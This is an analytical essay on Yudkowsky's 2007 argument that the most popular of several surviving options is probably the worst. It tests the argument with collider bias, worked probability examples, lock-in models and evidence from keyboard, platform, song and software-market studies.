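# "The Majority Is Always Wrong": Yudkowsky on popular options, contrarian ideas and who adopts them

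## What the 2007 post argues

"The Majority Is Always Wrong" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on human reasoning and artificial intelligence, published on 3 April 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement. It is about competition between options, such as rival products, methods, theories or beliefs. Yudkowsky argues that an option can last either because many people already use it or because it is better than its rivals, and that options with neither advantage soon disappear. The most popular option can therefore last without being good, while the less popular ones that people still hear about must have some merit. He concludes that the most popular surviving option is probably the worst.

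### Three views of probability

The idea came from a conversation between Yudkowsky and a coworker, Marcello. Yudkowsky said it was odd that frequentism, the prevailing view of probability among statisticians, was in his judgement the worst of the three main views. Marcello didn't find this odd, because any view worse than frequentism would have disappeared.

The three views differ on what a statement such as "this coin has a probability of one half of landing heads" is about. On the subjective interpretation, a probability is a degree of confidence, so the statement describes how unsure some reasonable person is about the toss. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is a physical tendency of the coin, or of the coin together with the way someone tosses it, to land heads. On the frequentist interpretation, it is the share of heads in a long run of tosses. In the version Yudkowsky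 had in mind, it is the limit of that share as the number of tosses goes to infinity, written P(A) = lim n(A)/n, where n(A) is the number of times outcome A turns up in n trials.

Yudkowsky gave his reason for ranking frequentism last in a parenthesis. He wrote that to talk about the limiting frequency of events that have not happened yet, one has to presume either uncertainty or propensity. For example, a frequentist who gives a probability of heads for a newly minted coin has to say what share of heads it would show over tosses that nobody has made, and needs some ground for saying so. If the ground is a fact about the coin, the frequentist is relying on a propensity, and if it is what he or she expects given what he or she knows, the probability is a degree of confidence. Alan Hájek makes a related objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.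 He writes that frequentists who appeal to an imaginary infinite sequence have "left empiricism behind", and that the finite runs people actually observe put no constraint on the limit, since a sequence could open with a thousand heads and still settle at one half.

Frequentists reject the ranking. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, disputes Hájek's point directly and reads the limit as a statement of fact. The longer experimenters repeat a trial under the same conditions, the closer the frequency comes to some fixed number, and Vervoort holds that experiments in every area of natural science confirm this. Vervoort also offers a definition that replaces the infinite limit with a stated degree of precision. Hubert (2021), in *Reviving Frequentism*, starts from physics and treats a probability as a long-run frequency that almost all the possible starting conditions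 of a physical system would produce. Hubert accepts that some ordinary talk of probability will need another interpretation. Vervoort's reply answers the complaint that limiting frequencies are fictions fairly well, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, because a believer in propensities can answer that "the same conditions" already describes a tendency in the set-up. The question is still open, so the example that prompted the post rests on a ranking that many competent people would dispute.

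Another weakness of the example is that frequentism's popularity depends on whom one asks. Hubert opens by reporting that philosophers regard it as dead, although it remains popular with statisticians. The post ranks interpretations of probability, but what statisticians favour is largely frequentism's methods. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that most statisticians would on the whole defend these methods. It argues for them from how well they perform and says little about what probability means. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he cares about the background theory, and that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why (Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief). Borsboom (2025) separated method from interpretation in a lecture to Dutch statisticians, saying that he regularly uses Bayesian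 statistics and then explaining why he is not a Bayesian.

Statistics does, however, clearly show the kind of advantage that popularity brings. *bayesics* (2026), a paper on software for Bayesian analysis, reports that frequentist statistics still dominate the life sciences despite a steep rise in Bayesian work. It suggests that the cause may be circular. Teachers teach frequentist statistics because regulators and journal editors expect it, and regulators and editors expect it because their own teachers taught it to them. Researchers in this situation have a good reason to use frequentist methods whatever the methods' merits.

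### From Macs to keyboards

Marcello's reply puzzled Yudkowsky at first, and Marcello explained it with a saying of Mac users that if Macs were worse than Windows PCs, no one would use them. In 2007 the great majority of personal computers ran Windows, so people who bought Macs gave up the benefits of a popular system, such as a larger choice of software and colleagues who knew how to use it. Some people bought Macs anyway, so Macs presumably offered them something in return. The same inference doesn't work for Windows, because those benefits gave people a reason to buy it even if it was no better.

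Yudkowsky turned the saying into a general rule. "You can survive by being popular, or by being superior", he wrote, and alternatives that are neither "quickly go extinct". The rule implies that an interpretation of probability both worse and less popular than frequentism would have vanished long ago. The subjective and propensity interpretations were never as popular as frequentism, so if they survive, they must be better.

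An idea survives, in this argument, if people still hear about it. A bad theory of probability may still appear in an old book and have a few believers, but a working statistician would no longer think to mention it. When Yudkowsky asked his readers for more cases, he asked about "several major alternatives that you've heard of". That restriction matters because the whole argument is about a selection effect, a pattern produced by which cases remain in view. Statisticians study such patterns as collider bias, in which two unrelated traits appear to be opposed because only cases high in one or the other get noticed.

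His next example was the Dvorak keyboard, whose inventor rearranged the letters to make typing faster and more comfortable than on the standard Qwerty layout. Yudkowsky used one and reported that his fingers travelled shorter distances and sweated less, that his hands felt less tired and that his carpal tunnel syndrome had gone away. He added that this didn't surprise him, since a Dvorak layout inferior to Qwerty would soon cease to exist. He knew that the evidence on keyboards was disputed, and that the dispute was political because critics had used Qwerty to accuse markets of failing. His own experience cannot settle the dispute, but the example shows how he meant the argument to work. He took the mere fact that some people still use Dvorak, despite the convenience of Qwerty, as evidence that it is good.

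He then stated two conditions. The first is a popularity effect, meaning that an option becomes easier or more rewarding to use because others use it. He counted even journal editors' preference for familiar usages as enough. The second is that one option dominates, with a few smaller niche options around it. He concluded that when both conditions hold, the dominant option is likely to be the worst in the group, "or at least strictly superior to none of the others".

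Without a popularity effect, having many users would not protect an option, and a poor leading option would lose them to its rivals. Without a clear leader, several options would have some protection, and there would be no single one to suspect. The argument also requires niche options to compete for the same work as the leader, though Yudkowsky did not say so. A commenter raised this point when rejecting programming languages as an example, because the popular families of languages do different things and do them reasonably well. Another commenter toyed with the prediction that Chinese would displace English as the international language, because only Chinese characters could be more disorderly than English, but conceded that the hypothesis was not meant to be used that way. The concession was right, because the argument implies that a leading option can keep its lead despite being poor,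 but gives no reason to expect an even worse one to overtake it.

### A strong conclusion and a fallback

Yudkowsky concludes that the leading option is probably the worst of the surviving options. His much weaker fallback claim is that it is not strictly superior to any of them. One option is strictly superior to another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

The strong conclusion implies the fallback, since an option that beat some rival on every count could not be the worst overall. If quality is a single score, the fallback nearly implies the strong conclusion too, because an option that scores higher than none of its rivals is last or tied for last. But most products and theories have several virtues, and then the fallback can be true while the strong conclusion is false. Suppose a best-selling camera scores 9 out of 10 for its pictures, 9 for its price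 and 4 for its battery, while a niche rival scores 3, 3 and 5. The best-seller is not strictly superior to the rival, because its battery is worse, but hardly anyone would call it the worse camera.

The post's reasoning supports the fallback much better than the strong conclusion. That some people put up with the inconvenience of a niche option suggests that it does at least one thing better than the leader, at least for them. The strong conclusion follows only if "superior" means "better overall than the leading option" and every niche option met that standard. A leader can stay popular without being good, but popularity doesn't make it bad, and it may have become popular because it was good.

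Later readers on LessWrong settled on the weaker claim. *Seq Rerun The Majority Is Always Wrong*, a thread that reopened discussion of the post, includes a summary from the site's wiki that describes the majority opinion as "rarely strictly superior to existing alternatives" and omits the claim that it is the worst. One participant noted that this weaker claim amounts to little, since anyone who passes over the obvious choice must have some reason for it.

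In an addendum, Yudkowsky quoted a reader called Metahacker, who had called the hypothesis "wrong, but only sometimes", and wrote that this sounded about right to him. His title is much bolder. The most popular option need not have a majority, since an option with 40 per cent of users leads four rivals with 15 per cent each. "Always" overstates a claim about what is probable under two stated conditions. "Wrong" is an odd word for a keyboard, and even the worst of three surviving theories may be close to the truth if the other two are closer still. The title makes more sense as a retort in an argument that the blog's contributors were already having.

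### The quarrel over majorities

Two weeks earlier, on 20 March 2007, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney had defended deference to the majority in *Philosophical Majoritarianism* (2007), a post on Overcoming Bias. He proposed that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgement, and that one should therefore start from the majority's view and leave it only for strong reasons. A blogger who read the post that day doubted, in *Believing in the Majority* (2007), that Finney entirely believed it.

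Finney pictured the range of opinion on a question as a bell curve, with the average at its peak and the truth somewhere to one side. The only people who would do worse by switching to the average are those whose opinions are already closer to the truth than the average is. They all lie on the same side of the peak, so they are always fewer than half. If the truth is half a standard deviation from the average, they make up about 34 per cent of the population. Their share shrinks as the average gets nearer to the truth or as opinion spreads more widely. Anyone might belong to this minority, but Finney thought people should be slow to assume that they do, because people tend to overrate their own judgement. *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, a reply on the same blog, welcomed the proposal and listed questions that would need answers, including whether to count people who do not understand the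 issue and what to do when the average differs from the view of the relevant experts.

Yudkowsky had attacked a mathematical argument for the same position in "The Error of Crowds", posted on 1 April, two days before the post on popular options. The argument uses an identity called the bias-variance decomposition. When a group makes numerical estimates, the squared error of the group's average equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the estimates. Whenever people disagree, the variance is positive, so the group's average has a smaller squared error than its members do on average. Yudkowsky objected that this is algebra, true of any set of numbers, and that it depends on squaring the errors. Suppose that two students overestimate an answer by 1 and by 9. Their squared errors are 1 and 81, which average 41, while their average guess is off by 5 and has a squared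 error of 25. If the penalty is instead the square root of the error, the students' penalties are 1 and 3, which average 2, while the penalty for their average guess is the square root of 5, about 2.24, so averaging does worse. (The reversal requires that everyone err in the same direction, as Yudkowsky acknowledged.) He thought the remaining question was whether a person can reasonably believe himself or herself to be a better judge than average, which the algebra cannot settle.

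Two days later he introduced the case of frequentism as an "anti-majoritarian effect", and Econlib (2007), an economics site, used the same adjective when it recommended the post to its readers. The post contradicts Finney less than the label suggests. Finney compared the majority's view with what one person would come up with alone, whereas Yudkowsky compared the leading option with the few rivals that have lasted beside it, so they can both be right. Someone who designs their own keyboard layout will very likely produce something worse than Qwerty, and Yudkowsky supposed that layouts worse than Qwerty had died out. His argument applies to the choice between Qwerty and Dvorak, and gives people no reason to prefer their own inventions.

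The argument also leaves aside how good a judge any particular person is, which was the central question in the dispute over averages. Yudkowsky had to assume that people notice quality to some extent and abandon poor options that few others use, but he needed no other assumptions about an option's supporters. Whether Dvorak typists are cleverer than Qwerty typists, more stubborn, or no different, the Dvorak layout's survival supports the same inference about its quality. He discussed what sort of person takes up an unpopular idea, and who stays with it, in separate essays later in 2007 and in 2009.

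## Why survivors can make the most popular option look worst

Yudkowsky's inference about Dvorak depends on the keyboard layouts that nobody uses any more. Suppose bad layouts die out if they have few users but survive if they have many. The popular layouts that remain will then be worse on average than the unpopular ones, even if popularity and quality were originally unrelated. This is an example of collider bias, also called Berkson's paradox.

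### Collider bias

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, examined studies that look for links between diseases among hospital patients. His example was diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. A patient without diabetes must have come to hospital for some other reason, and cholecystitis is one such reason, so it is more common among these patients than among people in general.

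Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Of 1,000 people, 100 have diabetes, 100 have gallbladder disease and 10 have both, which is what one would expect if the two diseases were unrelated. If everyone with either disease goes to hospital and nobody else does, the hospital has 190 patients. Only 10 of the 100 diabetics have gallbladder disease, but all 90 of the other patients do. A doctor who looked no further than the wards would conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder. (Real hospitals admit people for many other reasons, which weakens the effect.)

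*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (2020) defines a collider as a variable that two other variables influence. In Berkson's case the collider is admission to hospital. In early research on COVID-19 it was testing. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes how the first data contained too many severe cases, because hospitals tested their patients, and too many health workers, who took tests often because of their exposure. Working in health care therefore seemed to protect people against severe COVID-19. In Yudkowsky's argument the collider is survival, which popularity and quality both influence.

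### A worked example

Suppose every option has a quality score and a popularity score, each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 and independent of the other. An option survives if its two scores add up to at least 4. Six of the nine combinations survive. The three that don't are popularity 1 with quality 1 or 2, and popularity 2 with quality 1.

| Popularity | Average quality of all options | Quality scores that survive | Average quality of survivors |
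|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |

The correlation between popularity and quality is zero among all nine combinations and −0.5 among the six survivors. The average quality of the popular options stays at 2, while the average for the unpopular options rises because the weak ones are gone.

One commenter on the post proposed that successful companies really do get worse as they grow, because managers who are good at collecting revenue drive out the people who made the product good. That may well happen, but it is a different argument from collider bias, which would make the most popular companies look worse than the other survivors even if no company ever declined.

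Selection can also raise the chance that the most popular option is the worst, which the averages don't show. In one example, the leader has popularity 3 and two surviving rivals have popularity 2. The leader's quality is 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, and each rival's is 2 or 3 with equal chance. A leader with quality 1 is always strictly worst, which accounts for a third of cases. In another third, the leader has quality 2 and is strictly worst only if both rivals have quality 3, which has a chance of 1/4. That adds 1/12, for a total of 5/12, or 42 per cent. For three options that have gone through no selection, the chance is 5/27, or 19 per cent.

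Selection therefore more than doubles the leader's chance of being the worst, but that chance is still below one half, so "probably the worst" is too strong even in an example that suits the argument. The leader beats at least one rival a quarter of the time, when it scores 3 and the rivals do not both score 3.

The result is clearer when both rivals have popularity 1, because they can have survived only by scoring 3. The leader can therefore at best tie with them, which is Yudkowsky's fallback conclusion. The leader is also strictly worst two times in three, so the strong conclusion holds here too. Survival is stronger evidence of quality when an option has a smaller niche.

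The result also depends on how harsh the selection is. If an option needed a total of only 3 to survive, rivals at popularity 2 would survive whatever their quality, and the leader's chance of being strictly worst would drop back to 19 per cent. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to believe that people abandon poor options that are moderately popular.

### If quality makes options popular

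The example assumes that popularity and quality start out unrelated, which several commenters doubted. One asked how an option becomes popular if not by being better in some way. This commenter had owned a 3DO, a games console that sold poorly in the 1990s, and had taken comfort in thinking it was superior to the consoles everyone else was buying. In hindsight, the commenter thought the popular product was popular "simply because it was better".

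To allow for this, suppose the leader's quality is 3 with probability 2/3, and 2 or 1 with probability 1/6 each. Its average quality rises to 2.5, equal to the average for surviving rivals at popularity 2. Its chance of being strictly worst falls to 5/24, or about 21 per cent, and it is now twice as likely as either rival to be the best of the three.

| Case | Leader strictly worst | Leader beats at least one rival |
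|---|---|---|
| No selection | 19% | 48% |
| Surviving rivals at popularity 2 | 42% | 25% |
| Surviving rivals at popularity 1 | 67% | 0% |
| Surviving rivals at popularity 2, leader's popularity tracks quality | 21% | 50% |

This objection badly weakens the strong conclusion. It also weakens the fallback, which now fails half the time against rivals at popularity 2 but still holds against rivals at popularity 1. If the same good leader faced two rivals that had gone through no selection, it would be strictly worst only 9 per cent of the time. Selection therefore still multiplies the risk by 2.25, as it did before, but from a lower starting figure.

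Another commenter offered Toyota as a counterexample, saying its cars were both better and more popular than American ones. A reader asked in reply whether cars have a popularity effect at all, beyond perhaps being easier to get repaired. If they don't, the example doesn't meet Yudkowsky's conditions.

### How a worse option can take the lead

Where there is a popularity effect, an option may gain its lead before quality has much influence. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which option leads. In his model, two technologies, A and B, each become more rewarding as more people adopt them. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks the technology that is more rewarding for them at that moment, given how many users each already has. Half are R-users, who would prefer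 A if popularity made no difference, and half are S-users, who would prefer B.

Suppose A is worth 7 points to an R-user and 3 to an S-user, B is worth 4 and 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. Each new arrival is equally likely to be an R-user or an S-user, so B is better for the average user, by 6 points to 5. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead grows by one with each R-user and shrinks by one with each S-user. If A gets three adopters ahead, its popularity is worth 6 points more than B's, which outweighs S-users' 5-point preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on. If B gets two ahead, its popularity is worth 4 points more than A's, which outweighs R-users' 3-point preference for A, and everyone chooses B from then on.

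Either A or B must eventually take the market. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, treats the contest as a version of the gambler's ruin problem, in which a player bets until reaching a target or going broke. With fair bets, the chance of reaching one boundary first is the distance from the start to the other boundary divided by the distance between the two. The boundaries here are three steps up and two steps down, so A, the worse option, takes the market with probability 2/5. Three R-users in a row at the start are enough to make this happen. Economists call the result lock-in, because no newcomer gains by switching to B alone.

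The model makes it plausible that a leader can be mediocre, but it does not fit Yudkowsky's picture exactly. Arthur pointed out in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that the losing technology is shut out completely, leaving no niche rival to compare with the winner. Both technologies can last if the benefits of popularity level off. He also expected history to contain a "fossil record" of discarded technologies as good as the winners or potentially better, and thought steam cars might be among them. By his account, petrol cars gained their decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. If he is right, superior options can go extinct too, which contradicts Yudkowsky's remark that an option can survive by being superior. Yudkowsky's inference doesn't depend on that remark, however,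 because it requires unpopular survivors to be good, and it doesn't matter if many good options failed to survive.

Other economists doubt that bad leaders last. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, examined another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better once enough people have adopted it. Arthur concluded that everyone would choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that people who knew the payoffs and expected many adopters would choose B, and that an owner of B could pay early users to join and recover the money later. With 100 adopters, an owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on such payments and an owner of B up to 2,090, so B should win. They also pointed out that Sony's Betamax video recorders had the American market almost to themselves for nearly two years, then lost their lead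 within months of the arrival in 1977 of VHS machines that could record for four hours.

Their objection is strong for products that somebody owns but weaker for theories and methods. Nobody owns the propensity interpretation of probability, for example, so nobody can pay statisticians to adopt it and then charge later users.

### Different needs

Many of the commenters' objections were that people want different things. One said that some people choose the most popular web browser because it works with the most sites, while others prefer a rival for its features, so the rival's existence shows only that it is better for some people. Another called Yudkowsky's reasoning a reversed appeal to popularity, or "The Hipster's Fallacy". A participant in the 2011 LessWrong thread wanted to add a third condition to Yudkowsky's two, because different priorities are enough to explain why several options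 exist.

Arthur's two types of user can illustrate the problem. If the payoffs stay the same, but nine users in ten are R-users and the advantage of being ahead stops growing at 4 points, A will almost always take the lead. The S-users will still stay with B because they prefer it by 5 points. So B survives as a niche option, and its survival correctly shows that it is much better for S-users. But A is better for the average user, by 6.6 points to 4.4, before counting any benefit from its popularity.

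The strong conclusion fails here. The fallback holds, because A is not better than B for everyone, but it is useful here only to people who share the S-users' needs.

Sometimes it isn't clear which option is the most popular. A commenter noticed that the argument can be made against either system of measurement. Within the United States, the metric system is the niche option, and it survives among scientists because it makes calculation easier. Worldwide, the niche option is American customary units, which arguably survive because feet and degrees Fahrenheit suit everyday life. Both explanations may be true, but they can't both show that the other system is worse overall.

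People can also differ over risk. Another commenter described an unpopular option whose results are worse on average but occasionally spectacular. Suppose the popular option always pays 5, while the rival pays 10 three times in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 3.7. Gamblers may keep the rival in use, and those who win will be easy to notice. The rival's survival is then better evidence of its best results than of its usual ones.

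### Rivals that nobody mentions

Many options that are neither popular nor superior become obscure without going extinct. A participant in the 2011 thread gave the example of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who used a very slow computer with a Loongson processor because it let him run only free software. The participant used Linux but would still have chosen a Windows PC over that machine. Options worse than Windows therefore exist and have users, but they are so little known that mentioning them as serious alternatives seems perverse.

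If one counts the options that did not survive, the leader is not the worst, and the strong conclusion fails. The fallback is safer, because Stallman's computer did beat a Windows PC in the respect he cared about. Yudkowsky can also fairly reply that he asked only about alternatives people have heard of, but then the size of the effect depends on which options the observer knows. In the worked example, a newcomer who knows only the six surviving combinations sees a negative correlation between popularity and quality, while an expert who knows all nine sees none.

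### Sects and fringe medicine

Options can survive through loyalty as well as through popularity or quality. A commenter on the original post said that persecution can bind a small religious sect more tightly, and that its members may be looking for that bond. The 2011 thread raised the same problem by comparing Christianity with Heaven's Gate, a group whose members killed themselves in 1997. Christianity is the leading religion in the United States, and religion has a popularity effect, but it is hard to believe that Christianity is worse for its followers than Heaven's Gate was.

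The same participant then asked about medicine. Mainstream medicine is the leading option in the United States, and its popularity helps it, since doctors are easier to find than homeopaths and highway signs direct people to hospitals. Homeopathy and other alternatives survive in niches. Yudkowsky's two conditions therefore appear to hold, which implies that mainstream medicine should not be strictly superior to any of these alternatives. The participant doubted that many readers would accept this. Another participant agreed that it looked like a counterexample but then partly backtracked, arguing that standard treatment is often ineffective or too expensive and that homeopathy might be a cheap way to get a placebo effect for minor ailments.

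That defence saves the fallback by counting cheapness as a virtue. It works only for ailments that hardly need treatment, and it assumes that the remedy works as a placebo. For a patient with a serious infection, mainstream medicine is better in the respect that matters most, so medicine is a counterexample to the strong conclusion. It is also a counterexample to the fallback if treatments are judged by how well they cure disease.

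In the worked example, loyalty lets an option survive whatever its quality. If one of the two rivals at popularity 2 survives by loyalty alone, the leader's chance of being strictly worst falls from 42 to 28 per cent. If both do, it falls to 19 per cent, the same as with no selection. The argument is therefore better limited to cases in which people notice failure and can leave easily. A typist whose hands hurt can go back to Qwerty, but someone who leaves a sect may lose their friends, and a patient whose cold clears up may credit a remedy that did nothing. One could instead count belonging to a close group as a kind of quality, but then every survivor would be superior at whatever kept it alive, and a sect's survival is no evidence that its doctrines are true.

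### Options too new to have failed

New options cause similar trouble. One commenter in 2007 suggested looking for the effect soon in high-definition video discs, but the rival formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray, had gone on sale only the year before. A poor format could still have been on sale because its makers hadn't yet given up on it. An unpopular option in such a market may be excellent or may be about to disappear, so neither of Yudkowsky's conclusions has much support there. The remedy is to count only options that have had time to fail. That time varies a great deal. A typist can judge a keyboard within a few months, while a theory of probability may keep a few defenders for a generation after most of the field has dropped it.

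## What experiments and market studies found

Yudkowsky supported his rule with examples but gave no data on how popularity relates to quality in practice. It is easy to confuse the claim that popularity is a poor guide to quality with the claim that the leading option is worse than every rival that has lasted beside it. If popularity had no bearing on quality, the leader of three surviving options would be the worst one time in three, and the best just as often. Evidence that inferior products sometimes win therefore shows only that popularity is unreliable. To show that the leader is probably the worst survivor, a study would have to find that it ranks last in quality more than half the time.

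### Qwerty and Dvorak

The economic historian Paul David made the Qwerty keyboard famous among economists with a 1985 article, "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY", which argued that accidents early in the typewriter's history had locked typists into an inferior layout. According to the BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?*, most typists had already trained on Qwerty by the time August Dvorak, a professor of education in Seattle, designed his layout. Employers bought the machines that most typists could use, and mass production made those machines the cheapest. The story spread widely, and some people drew broad conclusions from it. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes a Los Angeles Times writer who thought history showed that "market share and technical superiority are rarely related".

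David relied on a 1944 trial in which the US Navy retrained typists on Dvorak keyboards. On This is True's *U.S. Navy Report on Dvorak*, the seller of a reprint calls the trial "complete and objective with very positive results". Liebowitz and Margolis objected in their 1990 article "The Fable of the Keys" that the Dvorak typists and the Qwerty typists in the comparison group were not alike, and that the Navy measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but for the Qwerty group it compared the average of the first four days with the average of the last four. A typist who gained one word per minute every day for 20 days would show an improvement of 19 words per minute by the first method and only 16 by the second.

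The General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956) describes a more even comparison, in which Earle Strong retrained ten Qwerty typists on Dvorak and gave ten others identical instruction on Qwerty. The retrained typists took about a month to regain their old speed and then improved more slowly than the Qwerty group, so Strong advised the government against switching. His trial shows that employers had little to gain from retraining experienced Qwerty typists. Yudkowsky's argument is about which layout is better for someone who knows both equally well, which the trial doesn't show.

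Later researchers found ways around this problem and reached similar estimates. *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, by Norman and Fisher, puts Dvorak's speed advantage at about 5 per cent. *How bad is QWERTY really?*, a review of the research on LessWrong, describes two other attempts. In 1975 Kinkead timed 22 people on each pair of successive keystrokes and used the results to calculate that the same text would take them 2.6 per cent less time on Dvorak. In 2014 Cho asked 15 people to type gibberish on a Qwerty keyboard. Some of the gibberish made their fingers move as they would when typing English on Dvorak, and some came from a scrambled version of Qwerty, so neither pattern was familiar. Twelve of the 15 were faster with the Dvorak pattern, and the overall difference was roughly 5 per cent.

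Earlier estimates ran as high as 50 per cent for routine office typing, but many of the early trials had poor comparison groups, and Dvorak himself conducted some of them. The smaller figures are more believable, and they also explain why few people switch. Someone who types for an hour a day would save about 18 hours a year from a 5 per cent gain, after spending from two days to more than three weeks regaining their old speed. There is much less evidence on comfort. The LessWrong review found hardly any research on whether Qwerty in particular causes injuries, and judged that posture and the shape of the keyboard probably matter more than the layout. It is therefore hard to generalise from Yudkowsky's report that his wrists recovered.

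Part of the dispute is about how Qwerty got its layout. Parkinson (1972), in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, repeated the popular story that Qwerty's inventor, Christopher Sholes, designed it to slow typists down. The LessWrong review rejects this, citing historical research that traces the layout to telegraph operators, who needed to type quickly. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, argue that Qwerty was an efficient design, which makes it a doubtful example of an inferior standard. But even if Qwerty suited the machines of the 1870s, it could still be slower than Dvorak on a modern keyboard.

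Current evidence on keyboards fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. Carpalx, a project that scores layouts by the finger effort they require, rates Dvorak above Qwerty and the newer Colemak above both. By its scores, the most popular of these three surviving layouts is the worst. Carpalx also rates Qwerty above the average random layout, and Norman and Fisher found that alphabetical layouts were slower than Qwerty, some of them much slower. These are the inferior and unpopular options that one would expect to die out. However, the scores depend on how Carpalx weighs different kinds of awkward movement, and both Dvorak and Colemak work the little finger harder than Qwerty does. Even if Qwerty is the worst of the three, the difference in speed is only a few per cent.

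### Platforms in the laboratory

People can argue about keyboards for decades because nobody knows for certain which layout is better. In a laboratory, experimenters can make one option better by paying participants more for using it. Hossain and Morgan (2009) did this in *The Quest for QWERTY* to test whether groups get stuck on an inferior platform, meaning a place where two kinds of user meet, such as an auction site for buyers and sellers.

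Each market had four participants, two of each kind, who simultaneously chose between platforms A and B. They earned more if participants of the opposite kind chose the same platform, and usually less if their competitor, the other participant of their own kind, did. In one version, each participant earned 9 points after fees if everyone chose A and 7 if everyone chose B. But once everyone was on B, nobody could gain by moving to A alone, because that earned only 1 point. To give B a head start, the experimenters made it the only platform for five rounds, then let participants choose freely for ten more.

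Participants moved together anyway. Hossain and Morgan ran sixty of these contests and reported that their subjects "never got stuck on the inferior platform" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, 2009). Morgan, Hossain and Minor (2011) later found the same in markets where the platforms differed mainly in quality. HKUST (2010), where Hossain worked, announced that the market "always goes to the superior platform".

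This depended on the payments. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with students at a Norwegian business school and at first got the same result, with people coordinating on the better platform more than 90 per cent of the time by the final contests. They then raised the payment for a participant who was on the inferior platform with both members of the opposite kind and no competitor, from 13 points before fees to 24. Everyone still earned more if all four chose A than if all four chose B. More than half of the participants chose A at first, but its share had fallen below 30 per cent by the last ten rounds. Heggedal and Helland's explanation is that people tended to repeat choices that had paid them well.

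Participants in these altered markets didn't settle on B either. They switched platforms between rounds 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent under the original payments, so Heggedal and Helland did not count the result as lock-in. They also found that people were about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had the head start, although this effect was less certain under the original payments.

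The experiments show that a popularity effect and a head start are not enough to keep a bad option in the lead, at least among four people who know exactly what each option pays and can switch every round for free. Typists and statisticians face much harder conditions. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether the leader is the worst of the options that survive, because when everyone moves to the better platform, the leader is the best option and no niche rival remains to compare it with.

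### Hit songs

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied a case in which people have to judge quality for themselves. In their online experiment, published in 2006, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the people who saw these counts into eight separate groups. Every song started with zero downloads in each group, so it had eight chances to become a hit. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts.

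When people could see the counts, the most popular songs became even more popular, and success became harder to predict because different groups produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any level of success. Popularity therefore gave some indication of quality, but an unreliable one.

This is good evidence that chance and imitation can put a mediocre option in the lead. It does not test Yudkowsky's conclusion, because every song stayed on the list even if few people downloaded it. It supports the commenters who objected that quality helps make options popular.

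### Nineteen computer markets

Real markets come closer to the conditions in Yudkowsky's argument because unpopular products can disappear from them. In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) collected records of 19 markets for personal-computer products, mostly software, from the 1980s and 1990s. They chose these markets because economists expected popularity effects to be strong there. Most had two or three competing firms and one dominant brand. Two trained raters scored product quality on a scale up to 10 from the text of reviews in computer magazines.

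Leading brands held first place for an average of 3.8 years, and in 17 of the 19 markets at least one brand overtook a larger rival. In 30 of the 34 cases, the rising brand already had the better reviews or had gained them that year or a few years before.

| Market | Old leader and challenger | Challenger ahead in reviews | Challenger ahead in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Lotus, Excel | 1989 | 1993 |
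| Personal finance | Managing Your Money, Quicken | 1988 | 1990 |
| Word processors | WordStar, WordPerfect | 1985 | 1989 |
| Word processors | WordPerfect, Word | 1991 | 1993 |

Tellis and colleagues concluded that the best product generally ends up in the lead, which is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's strong conclusion. The delays in the table leave some room for his argument. They total 12 of the 39 years covered by the records of these three markets, so the leader had worse reviews than a rival for nearly a third of the time. Someone comparing spreadsheets in 1991 would have found the most popular one inferior to Excel. But a leader with one better rival isn't necessarily the worst option. WordPerfect trailed Word in the reviews from 1991, while WordStar, whose scores had been falling since 1984, was presumably worse than either. A former leader can keep some of its users for years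 after it stops being good, and while it remains on the market, the current leader is unlikely to be the worst product.

Popularity helped too, but how much is disputed. Tellis and colleagues found that a brand's market share rose both when its reviews improved and when its number of recent users grew, and they considered quality the stronger influence. In a comment the journal printed in *Quality May Not Win*, alongside others including Ratchford (2009), Peter Rossi pointed out that the coefficient for users was almost twice the one for quality. Tellis and colleagues replied that the two were on different scales. When they measured each influence in units of its own typical variation, quality had the larger effect, 0.345 compared with 0.197. Their reply answers Rossi's point about the coefficients, but popularity has a substantial effect in both comparisons.

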